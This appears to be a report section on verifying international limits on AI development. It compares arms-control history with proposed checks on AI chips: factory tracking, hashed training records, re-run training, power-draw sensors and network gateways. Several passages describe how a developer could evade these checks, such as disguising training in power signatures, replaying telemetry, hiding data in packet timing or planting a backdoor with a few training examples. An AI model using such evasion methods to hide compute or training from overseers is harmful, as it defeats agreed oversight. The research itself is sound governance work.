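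The United States and China would face a milder version of this problem if they reached an agreement before either had superintelligence, since neither would have to surrender it. But the United States has far more computing power. It would probably want to keep its chips running until it could inspect China effectively, and China would be reluctant to reveal its data centres while the Americans could still race.

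### What satellites could count

In 1972, the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced the first American and Soviet limits on long-range nuclear forces. The interim agreement capped missile silos and submarine launch tubes, and it needed no inspectors because satellites could count both. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide weapons from them.

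The agreement did not limit how many warheads each missile could carry. Both sides fitted their missiles with several, so the number of warheads grew while the number of launchers stayed within the limits. A cap on computing power would have the same weakness, because better algorithms would allow developers to build more capable systems without exceeding it.

Satellites were also poor at judging a missile's quality. American analysts judged it from telemetry, the radio signals a missile sends back during a test flight. SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but the United States never ratified, allowed changes to old missiles but restricted new types. The Soviets encoded much of their telemetry despite a loosely worded promise not to. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*, the encoding could make it impossible to tell a new missile from a modified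 one.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, also from 1972, limited defences against long-range missiles. Each country could build new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a radar far inland can also guide interceptors. Such radars take years to build, so a forbidden one would be an early sign that a state was planning a national missile defence.

In July 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that had been under construction for several years. American satellites could make out objects four inches across, but cloud and the long northern nights had helped to hide a structure many storeys high. The Soviets said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but an internal note from December 1986, published by George Washington University, shows that they knew better. Its author, Vitaly Katayev, wrote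 that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inland.

The Soviet Union stopped building the radar in October 1988. A year later its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, called it an "open violation" (Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*), and workers began taking it down in about May 1990 (Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990)). The United States had made dismantling the radar a condition for a new treaty on long-range weapons.

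By the standard of effective verification, satellites had succeeded. They found the radar about four years before American officials expected it to work, and the Soviets would also have needed many interceptors for a national defence. In 1985 the Reagan administration was accusing Moscow of 14 certain or possible violations of arms agreements, but the head of its arms control agency said that none had yet harmed American security. The United States could safely take seven years to get the radar removed, but that would be too long to stop a secret superintelligence project.

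### Inspectors at the factory gate

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 was much more intrusive. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, including those without nuclear warheads. By May 1991 the United States had destroyed 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001).

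Inspectors first visited every site either side had declared, 31 American and 133 Soviet, to check the numbers. They then watched the missiles being destroyed, confirmed that sites had closed, and made short-notice visits, up to 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. Over 13 years the Americans carried out 851 inspections and the Soviet side 540.

Each country could also keep up to 30 inspectors permanently outside one of the other's missile plants. The Americans chose Votkinsk, in the Urals, which had assembled the SS-20, a missile the treaty banned, and was now making the SS-25, a longer-range missile the treaty allowed. *A Status Report on INF Inspections*, from the National Academies Press, explains that the two looked much alike, so a factory that openly made one could have secretly made the other. The same problem arose at missile bases, where the missiles carried their warheads.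 *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors there measured neutrons from the warheads. An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so they gave off different patterns of radiation, and inspectors could tell them apart without learning how the warheads worked.

The United States proposed letting inspectors visit any suspicious site at any time, but withdrew the idea in 1987 after the Soviets showed they might accept it. American agencies and weapons companies did not want Soviet inspectors in their buildings. The final treaty therefore limited inspections to declared sites and relied on satellites and spies to watch the rest.

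Inspections under the INF Treaty ended on schedule in May 2001. Daniel Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, later said in *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF)* that Russia had probably begun secretly developing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, by the mid-2000s and had finished testing it by 2015. Russia tested the missile from both fixed and mobile launchers. The treaty allowed some long flights from fixed test launchers, for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and short flights from mobile ones. Analysts therefore had to connect tests that could each appear legal on their own.

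American intelligence took about six years to decide that the tests broke the treaty, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty*, and the United States first raised the matter with Russia in 2013. Russia denied it, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. Even if inspections had continued, inspectors at Votkinsk would not have seen the missile, because another company had designed it. The INF inspections were excellent at confirming that known missiles were gone, but much less suited to finding a new one.

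### Declared nuclear sites and hidden ones

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, allows only five states to have nuclear weapons. The others promise not to build them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). For the first two decades, each state declared its nuclear material, and inspectors compared its records with what they could count, weigh and seal. They could tell whether declared uranium had gone missing but seldom looked for uranium that a state had never declared.

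Iraq hid uranium enrichment work from inspectors in the 1980s, after the bombing of its Osirak reactor. IAEA inspectors regularly visited the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and reported that they could account for the declared material. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on enrichment in other buildings at the same site and elsewhere. One of their methods used large electromagnets, an approach from the Manhattan Project that most experts considered obsolete and few were watching for.

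Inspectors discovered how far Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had got only after the country lost the Gulf War in 1991, when the Security Council gave them powers that no state had accepted voluntarily. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as inspectors photographed lorries carrying away enrichment equipment. The programme had by then been running for most of a decade. Earlier visits to declared buildings had found little wrong because Iraq was cheating elsewhere, sometimes only a short walk away.

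The IAEA did better in North Korea, which let inspectors in during 1992. The government declared that it had separated only about 90 grams of plutonium, on one occasion in 1990. After separation, plutonium slowly decays into other elements, so a laboratory can estimate when it was separated. Within months of the first inspections, the agency knew from samples taken at the site that the declaration was false. The samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, and it might have had much more than it admitted.

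The International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two North Korean sites that seemed to hold nuclear waste, based partly on American satellite photographs. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A deal with the United States froze its plutonium production from 1994, but collapsed in 2002 after Washington accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested its first bomb. Inspectors had detected the problem quickly and governments had 14 years to respond, but none found an effective response that it was willing to carry out.

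In 1997 the IAEA adopted the Additional Protocol to help inspectors find sites that states had not declared. A state that accepts it must report on its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, some research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of nuclear material. The protocol is voluntary. About 140 states have brought it into force, but North Korea has not. An AI agreement that covered only registered data centres would repeat the mistake the protocol was meant to correct.

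### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans germ weapons but did not provide for inspectors. A state that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government signed the convention and then greatly expanded its weapons programme under the cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

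The West had one large clue from April 1979, when anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected an accident at a military laboratory, but the Soviet government blamed infected meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Convincing evidence of the wider programme came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak.

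Inspectors alone might not have exposed the programme. In January 1991 American and British experts toured four Biopreparat sites and saw equipment that seemed unsuited to civilian work, including chambers for testing explosions. Their hosts insisted the work was defensive, and the visitors could not prove otherwise. Negotiators later tried to add verification to the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001. Daley attributes the failure partly to the difficulty of telling weapons work from ordinary biology, and partly to disputes over commercial secrets, biological defence and export controls.

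The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Its inspectors watched states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in 2023. They also visit chemical factories. Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country, and that country has no right to refuse, but no member demanded one in the treaty's first 25 years.

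Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to strike. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and other countries had removed all of it by mid-2014. OPCW experts soon found gaps in the declaration, including traces of nerve agents at places where Syria said it had never kept any, and Syria repeatedly changed its account. In April 2017 sarin killed about 90 people in Khan Shaykhun, and UN and OPCW investigators held the government responsible. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate.

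Inspectors could start to search freely only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The OPCW estimated that they might need to inspect more than 100 sites, while Assad had declared 27. The inspectors had removed most of a large arsenal, which would count as a success for many purposes. But Syria kept enough to kill people, and a superintelligence agreement could fail because of a much smaller omission.

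### How New START lapsed

New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, took effect in February 2011. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each could make 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons (State Department, *New START Treaty Implementation Update*, 2012). At a missile base, inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads, which a satellite can't do.

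Permanent monitoring at the Votkinsk missile plant had already ended, and Russia refused to restore it. New START instead required Russia to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so that American satellites could watch. Each missile also had a unique identifier. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* judged that these measures would still reveal any violation large enough to matter militarily.

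Both governments suspended inspections in 2020 because of COVID-19, long before the treaty ended. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the United States tried to restart them in 2022, but Russia refused. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, and data exchanges stopped too. According to an article from the Russian International Affairs Council, this reduced the treaty to promises made in good faith.

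In its report for 2024, the State Department found no large violation but thought that Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number". The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes that this judgement came from national technical means. Four years after the last inspection, the United States could still rule out a major build-up but could not say whether Russia was keeping to the limit.

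New START expired on 5 February 2026, and no binding limit has replaced it. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for another year, without verification. The United States never formally replied (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*), and President Trump instead called for a new, "modernized" treaty. Russia then said it would respect the old limits as long as the United States did. In late September a Kremlin spokesman said that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

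On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said that it set no ambitious goals. One faint sign of movement was that Xi's published remarks left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

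Russia and China both now tie arms control to other disputes. Russia stopped cooperating because of Ukraine, and China dropped nuclear talks with the United States because of arms sales to Taiwan. The Federation of American Scientists considers it implausible that American, Russian or Chinese inspectors will visit one another's nuclear sites in the near future. Inspectors in AI data centres would need similar permission from the same governments.

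### Whether AI shares the conditions for success

Verification worked best when an agreement limited objects that inspectors could count. A missile is large, cannot be duplicated at will and has to be kept somewhere. Chips and data centres have some of these qualities, but a trained model is a file its owner can copy. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors can make physical measurements that any trained expert can check, such as the neutron counts used to distinguish an SS-20 from an SS-25. No test of an AI model yet gives similarly conclusive evidence about the harm it might do.

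Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, expects AGI to be as hard to control as earlier information technologies. States have signed binding treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but have agreed only to voluntary norms and confidence-building measures for cyberweapons, and to nothing for industrial automation. The comparison is persuasive for finished AI systems, which can be copied and hidden like other software. It is less persuasive for building them, at least while that takes a gigawatt of electricity. Physical form does not guarantee control either, since the convention against biological weapons such as anthrax failed.

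Production chokepoints helped too. Inspectors at Votkinsk could watch a single plant instead of searching the Soviet Union for missiles, and the IAEA concentrates on plutonium and enriched uranium because a bomb needs one or the other and both are hard to make. This is where AI most resembles past successes, because very few factories can make the most advanced chips. But Iraq got round a chokepoint by using an old enrichment method that nobody was watching, and a developer might do the same with older chips or more efficient algorithms. Monitoring chip factories also wouldn't account for the millions of AI chips that companies have already installed.

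Slow breakout is the condition AI is least likely to meet. The table shows how long several violations lasted before outsiders had strong evidence of them.

| Violation | Began | Strong evidence | Main source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Soviet germ weapons** | 1975, when the ban took effect | 1989 | A defector |
| **Krasnoyarsk radar** | About 1979 | 1983 | A satellite |
| **Iraqi uranium enrichment** | Early 1980s | 1991 | Inspections after a war |
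| **North Korean plutonium** | About 1989 | 1992 | Laboratory samples |
| **Russian 9M729 missile** | Mid-2000s | About 2013 | American intelligence |
| **Syrian chemical weapons** | 2013, when Syria joined | From 2014 | Inspectors' samples and interviews |

Once inspections began, the two quickest discoveries were in North Korea and Syria, where inspectors could check a new declaration against physical traces. The others took years. Most of these delays were tolerable because the violator was still far from its goal or could gain only a limited advantage. Even now, without New START, the United States would need many months to load more warheads onto its submarines and several years to refill 50 empty silos. It could arm its bombers within days or weeks, but Russia would still be able to retaliate. A state that automated its AI research might reach superintelligence in less time than it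 took to start most of these investigations.

Political will mattered more than any technique. Inspectors got into Votkinsk because Mikhail Gorbachev decided that an agreement was worth more than secrecy, and the New START inspections ended over the war in Ukraine although they still worked. Industry support also mattered. Large chemical companies supported inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, while American drug companies helped to defeat the proposed inspections for biological weapons. Fujimoto and Benz, drawing on Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, point out that governments led the development of nuclear weapons but private companies lead in AI. An AI agreement would need those companies' cooperation, and neither Washington nor Beijing has yet shown that it would accept foreign inspectors in the companies' data centres.

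### The agreements that states chose to sign

These cases probably make verification look more reliable than it is, because states mostly sign agreements they expect to be able to check. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were hard to verify, and SALT capped silos because satellites could count them. Monitors may therefore report few violations partly because negotiators had already dropped whatever was hardest to monitor. The cases also leave out an unknown number of agreements that governments never attempted because checking them looked hopeless, and a ban on automated AI research might have been one of them.

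The Biological Weapons Convention is the main exception. Governments signed it without any means of checking compliance, partly because the United States had already given up its own germ weapons in 1969 and thought them of little military use. Few governments that believed in superintelligence, if any, would think the same of it.

Some violations may never have been found. If Pasechnik had stayed in Leningrad, or if Iraq had not invaded Kuwait and lost, a large programme could have gone on for years longer, and historians would have less reason to call the inspections a failure.

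Governments can make a limit easier to check before they agree to it. Daley describes how an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect nuclear explosions, including underground ones. Their work went into the monitoring system for the comprehensive test ban treaty, which states signed in 1996. The treaty is still not in force, and American and Chinese officials have been meeting quietly in 2026 to discuss American allegations that China has resumed testing. Daley wants similar joint trials for AI, but in short cycles, because he does not think AI governance can wait two decades.

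## Verifying AI chips and what they compute

Training a forbidden model leaves no physical trace on a chip that would distinguish it from one used for other work. Inspectors of AI data centres therefore need records made while the chips were running, and can't rely on physical traces as nuclear inspectors did with North Korean plutonium. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a scheme that later work builds on. (Chinchilla was a language model from DeepMind.) AI chips would occasionally save a copy of the model held in their memory. Developers would keep enough records to prove how they had trained it, and governments would monitor the chip trade so that nobody could collect a large number of untracked chips. The scheme would not affect consumer devices, and would keep models and training data confidential.

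Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit how much compute anyone could use to train a model, and each declared its AI data centres. Even if neither country hid any sites, inspectors would have to check that the declared chips were there and find out what those chips had been computing.

### Counting and locating chips

New chips are easiest to count at the factory, because so few companies can make them. Most developers use graphics processing units (GPUs) for AI, and *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists the bottlenecks in making them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few dozen plants at most could record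 each chip's serial number and follow it through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten would halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track.

China already makes very few AI chips compared with Nvidia, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's output could be only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory. But only Beijing could let inspectors into the Chinese factories.

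The chips that companies have already installed are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, of about 20 million AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming owners, and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown buyers. At that point, the data centres it had located held only 15 per cent of the total, though it has located many more since.

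Estimates for China alone are very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the country's supply at the equivalent of 2.8 million Nvidia H100 chips, about an eighth of the world's total, with a 90 per cent range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. This includes compute that Chinese companies rent from data centres abroad. To count this rented compute, a registry would have to record who was using chips as well as where they were.

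Smuggling makes sales records less reliable. CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers took about 140,000 AI chips to China in 2024, though the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia for 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Beijing might leave smuggled chips out of its declaration to avoid admitting that Chinese companies had bought chips exported in breach of American rules. An amnesty for past purchases could make an honest declaration more likely.

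Once a state has declared its chips, inspectors can check a random sample. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest doing this from manufacture until destruction, using cameras and hard-to-copy identifiers. If a state registers a million chips and has secretly moved 10,000 of them, checking 300 at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If it has moved only 1,000, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

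A visual check may not be enough. In March 2026 the US authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two colleagues over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to divert Nvidia servers to China. According to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*, they allegedly used dummy equipment to pass audits. Inspectors could make dummies harder to pass off by having each sampled chip perform a calculation and sign the answer with a secret key stored inside it.

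The same key could help inspectors locate a chip without visiting it. An inspector's server would send the chip a message and time the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within five milliseconds means the chip is at most 750 kilometres away. That would show whether the chip was in Texas or Shanghai, but not which building it was in. Someone who copied the key could also reply from a different place, so these checks would supplement inspections rather than replace them.

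A registry could also help a rival plan sabotage. The state could reduce this risk by handing over the list in sealed digital form and opening only the entries that inspectors picked. But inspectors would still visit those sites, and the locations of the largest sites are already public.

### One training run, from declaration to check

Knowing a chip's location is not enough to tell whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Most proposals for finding out depend on hashes, which are short strings of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file gives a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. A laboratory can therefore hand over the hash of a secret file today and prove later that it has not altered the file.

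Suppose an American laboratory trains a model in a declared data centre, with Chinese inspectors checking that it stays under the agreed limit. Put together, the main proposals would work roughly like this:

1. The laboratory declares which chips it will use and for how long. It hands over hashes of its code, its training data and the untrained model, but keeps the files.
2. During training it regularly saves a snapshot of the model's weights and hands over the hash. Monitors on the network cables record hashes of the data that passes through them.
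3. Afterwards the inspectors choose some of the intervals between snapshots at random. The laboratory can't know in advance which ones they will pick.
4. The laboratory takes the files for those intervals to a secure facility. Computers there recalculate the hashes, then repeat the training from one snapshot to see whether it produces the next.
5. The inspectors add up all the declared work and compare it with what the chips could have done in that time. A large gap might mean that the chips were also doing something else.
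6. Only an agreed answer leaves the facility, for example that the run matched its declaration and stayed under the limit.

Both parts of the fourth step are necessary. A matching hash proves that the laboratory has not changed its records, but the records could have been false from the start. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that performs both checks for customers who pay a company to train a model. The system repeats the chosen part of the training in a trusted execution environment, a sealed-off part of a computer designed so that even the owner cannot read its contents.

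Checking records at random reduces the work of verification. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that 3,200 random checks have a 96 per cent chance of exposing a laboratory that misreports 0.1 per cent of its records, however many records there are. But if only one record in a million is false, the same number of checks has about a 0.3 per cent chance of finding one. One false record hardly matters for a limit on compute, but it could matter a great deal for a rule against hidden behaviour, because a developer can plant a backdoor in a model with a few pieces of training data.

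### Getting two computers to agree

An honest laboratory could fail the check because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each small number disappears in the rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. AI chips split long sums among thousands of circuits, and different chips split them differently, so the results of two honest runs gradually diverge. Inspectors could allow for small differences, but a cheat could then hide changes within that margin.

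In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed the drift by making every machine add in the same order and round in the same way. Their company, Gensyn, trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights under these rules. Anyone can now repeat any step of the training on a single ordinary computer and get the same result, down to the last bit. Since nobody could repeat the whole run on one machine, the researchers want many volunteers to check a few steps each. This demonstrates step four, but in an easy case. The model is far smaller than a frontier model, and all its data are public, so there were no secrets to protect. The fixed order also makes the chips slower.

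If inspectors cannot dictate how a laboratory does its arithmetic, they may still be able to reproduce it. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) worked out how Nvidia's chips round numbers and copied this on an ordinary processor. In all their tests, on three Nvidia chip designs, they exactly reproduced the chips' matrix multiplications, which make up most of the arithmetic in training. Chinese inspectors could thus check American work on processors they trusted. This would be slow, though, and one expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip on other hardware costs around 10,000 times as much as using the chip, so inspectors could check only very small samples this way.

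### Finding work that nobody declared

Repeating the declared work shows that it happened, but the chips may have done other work as well. One way to check is to monitor the data entering and leaving the building. Cankaya and colleagues have designed a "Secure Gateway Device" that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and hash all the traffic. Inspectors could pick any hash and require the laboratory to produce the data behind it and show which declared work the data came from. The device would also rewrite unused parts of the data packets and even out their timing, because a cheat could hide messages in either.

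This would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out over the network, but it would not stop a laboratory from training one. Guards would have to make sure nobody carried the model out on a drive. The design also leaves customers' questions to the model unaltered, so hidden messages could still get in. A bigger gap for an agreement on superintelligence is that a laboratory secretly running automated researchers might only want to send out their ideas, and a description of a better algorithm takes up a tiny fraction of the space a model does.

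Another way is to measure the electricity that chips use. Training has a recognisable pattern because the chip alternates between processing a batch of data and updating the model's weights, which takes less power. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not analysed before.

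They then tried to disguise training in four ways, testing the software on each disguise after teaching it about the others. It caught three of the four at least 99 per cent of the time. The hardest to detect was updating only a small set of added weights and mixing these updates with ordinary use of the model. The software caught this 48 to 88 per cent of the time, but at least 98 per cent of the time once they added a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

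Chips already report their own power use, temperature and activity. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine of these readings, taken once a second, to detect training without measurably slowing the chips. A more detailed method that the paper cites adds 1,200 to 5,300 per cent to the running time. The telemetry method was about 98 per cent accurate, but its accuracy fell to 43 per cent against the hardest disguise. The operator's own software supplies the readings, so a dishonest operator could replay old ones. The method is therefore more useful to companies checking their customers than to rival states.

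Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, taught software to recognise the declared work and raise an alarm at anything else, rather than to recognise training. In a test on one chip, the software caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too few for a reliable rate, but at that rate a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to ignore most single alarms and look for patterns across many chips.

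A more worrying weakness is that inspectors must record the permitted work on the laboratory's own chips, and the laboratory could secretly train a model while they do so. In Kimpson's test, adding about 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of these recordings made the software miss the best-hidden training, with no sign that anything was wrong. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings closely and regularly test the software with hidden training of their own. Kimpson used a tiny model and did not test the disguise that gave Gargiulo and Kulp the most trouble.

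Power readings are much worse at measuring how much work a chip has done. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the same kind of operation on an Nvidia A100 could use from 1.1 to 2.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. A cheat could choose declared work that used little energy, let inspectors assume that it used a lot, and use the difference for hidden work. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because the hidden work could use less precise numbers, which the chip processes faster. The 116 per cent is an upper limit, but they also devised a schedule that would hide at least 41 per cent.

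The limit fell to about 6 per cent if inspectors could repeat the declared work and measure how much energy it needed, and the agreement added other restrictions. That is a large improvement, but at Colossus 2 in Memphis 6 per cent would still be equivalent to about 66,000 H100 chips, not far below the whole of Huawei's site at Horinger.

### Limiting the links between chips

An agreement could also make large training runs impractical by slowing the connections between groups of chips. When groups train one large model together, each works on different data and then shares its proposed changes to the weights with the others. For a model with a trillion weights, that might be two terabytes at every step. Over a link that carries 10 gigabits a second, one exchange would take about 27 minutes, while sending an answer to a customer would take a tiny fraction of a second. Inspectors would need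 to check only the cables and switches, and would learn little about the models.

Developers could get round such a limit by compressing the changes or sharing them less often. Each group could still train a smaller model on its own, or run automated researchers that exchanged only text. Limits on links are therefore better suited to enforcing a ban on very large training runs than a ban on automated AI research. These limits are at the design stage, although ordinary network equipment can already restrict how much data passes through a cable.

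### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Any monitor that checks a laboratory might also be used to spy on it. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to work out a model's structure and even its weights. A power sensor would therefore need strict limits on what it records and sends. Hashes are much safer because they reveal nothing about the files, though their number may still indicate how busy a data centre is.

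Nobody knows how to prove that a complex chip has not been tampered with, which makes it hard to build the obvious solution, a monitoring device that both sides trust. Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes sabotage that changes only the impurities in a chip's silicon and is almost impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms controllers spent three decades trying and failing to build electronics that both sides could trust.

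Cankaya and colleagues therefore designed their gateway so that neither side has to trust the other's processors. The hashes travel to the inspectors through an optical fibre, and an optical splitter gives the laboratory a copy of everything the inspectors receive. The laboratory can calculate the same hashes and confirm that nothing else has left the building. The splitter has no software or hidden circuits, so both sides can examine it.

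Secrets are harder to protect when inspectors re-run the work, because the laboratory must then supply the real model, code and data. Baker and colleagues suggest a room within a room. If China were checking American work, it would supply, guard and operate the computers in the inner room so that it could trust the result. The United States would control the outer room, where it would block radio signals, search people as they left and limit how much information came out. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, prefer a neutral data centre that the states would build and secure together, where neither could see the other's data.

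In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a June 2026 working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya proposes running the checks in isolated rooms at the laboratory's site, so that confidential data never leaves it, even in encrypted form. A government that fears theft seems more likely to accept this than a neutral data centre, which would hold both countries' most valuable files in one place. But Cankaya's plan would require many secure rooms instead of one, and inspectors would have to work on their rival's territory. Either way, laboratories would have to store huge amounts of data for as long as inspectors might ask for it.

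Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10 per cent as much as the chips it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, 1 per cent would be $30 million. Nobody has built a complete system to test whether this target is achievable.

### Six layers of verification

Each of these methods has gaps, so Baker and colleagues propose using several at once. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself:

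- security features inside the AI chips
- monitors on network cables
- sensors that measure power and other physical signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence services

Security features inside the chips would give the clearest view, because the chip could sign a record of exactly what it had computed. Some AI chips already offer "confidential computing", which keeps data sealed while the chip works on it. But China would have to trust American-designed chips, and the United States would have to trust Huawei's. Intel counted 55 weaknesses in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of such features. Companies can't fix many such flaws once a chip is made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion, and the world now has several times that much AI compute.

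Devices outside the chip avoid much of this, because engineers can keep them simple and fit them to existing data centres. However, the most revealing network monitors would have to read the traffic between individual chips, which would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Precise checks might also need a sensor for every chip, which would mean millions of them.

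The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. A secret project on the scale of past frontier models would have involved many potential whistleblowers. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to Gemini. But a government could limit a project to a small group of loyal, closely watched staff, and this will get easier as AI takes over more of the research. Whistleblowers may therefore be least useful once a laboratory has automated nearly everything, which is the situation that worries governments most.

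Several layers are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Three methods that each catch half of all cheating would together catch 87.5 per cent if their failures were independent. If all three checked only the chips on a false list, adding more such methods would not help. Baker and colleagues' layers are more varied, since a spy or an unhappy engineer might reveal chips that no sensor covers.

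### How soon states could verify an agreement

Harack and colleagues published their report at Oxford University's Martin AI Governance Initiative in July 2025. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that:

- developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency
- better algorithms quickly increase what a given amount of compute can do
- armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work
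- treaties may have to cover even that secret work

Harack and colleagues still concluded that states could verify rules on computing in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, though not today. Some agreements would be easier, and states could already verify a project in which they pooled AI resources. The researchers are unsure whether states could verify a system for detecting and responding to AI emergencies, even after five years of work. They expect only limited success with AI weapons in that time, because weapons move around and armies are unlikely to let a rival examine their software.

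Even with these pessimistic assumptions about technology, the conclusion depends on considerable optimism about governments, because the United States and China would have to let each other inspect all the hardware in the relevant data centres and then monitor it continuously. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that none of this will happen without political will. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the engineering. They found a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that cheats could get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

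The table gives the state of each method in December 2026 and what it might reveal to a rival.

| Method | Readiness | What it could still expose |
|---|---|---|
| **Tracking chips from the factory** | Designed | How much compute a state has, and where |
| **Inspections and cameras** | In use at nuclear sites | The layout and weak points of a data centre |
| **Location checks by signal timing** | Designed | The rough location of each chip |
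| **Exact re-running of training** | Demonstrated on a small public model | The model and data, if the facility leaks |
| **Hashing network monitors** | Designed, with early software versions | How busy the data centre is |
| **Power sensors** | Demonstrated on single chips | Possibly the model's structure |
| **Confidential computing** | In commercial use, but not secure enough for rival states to rely on | Whatever a flaw in the chip lets out |
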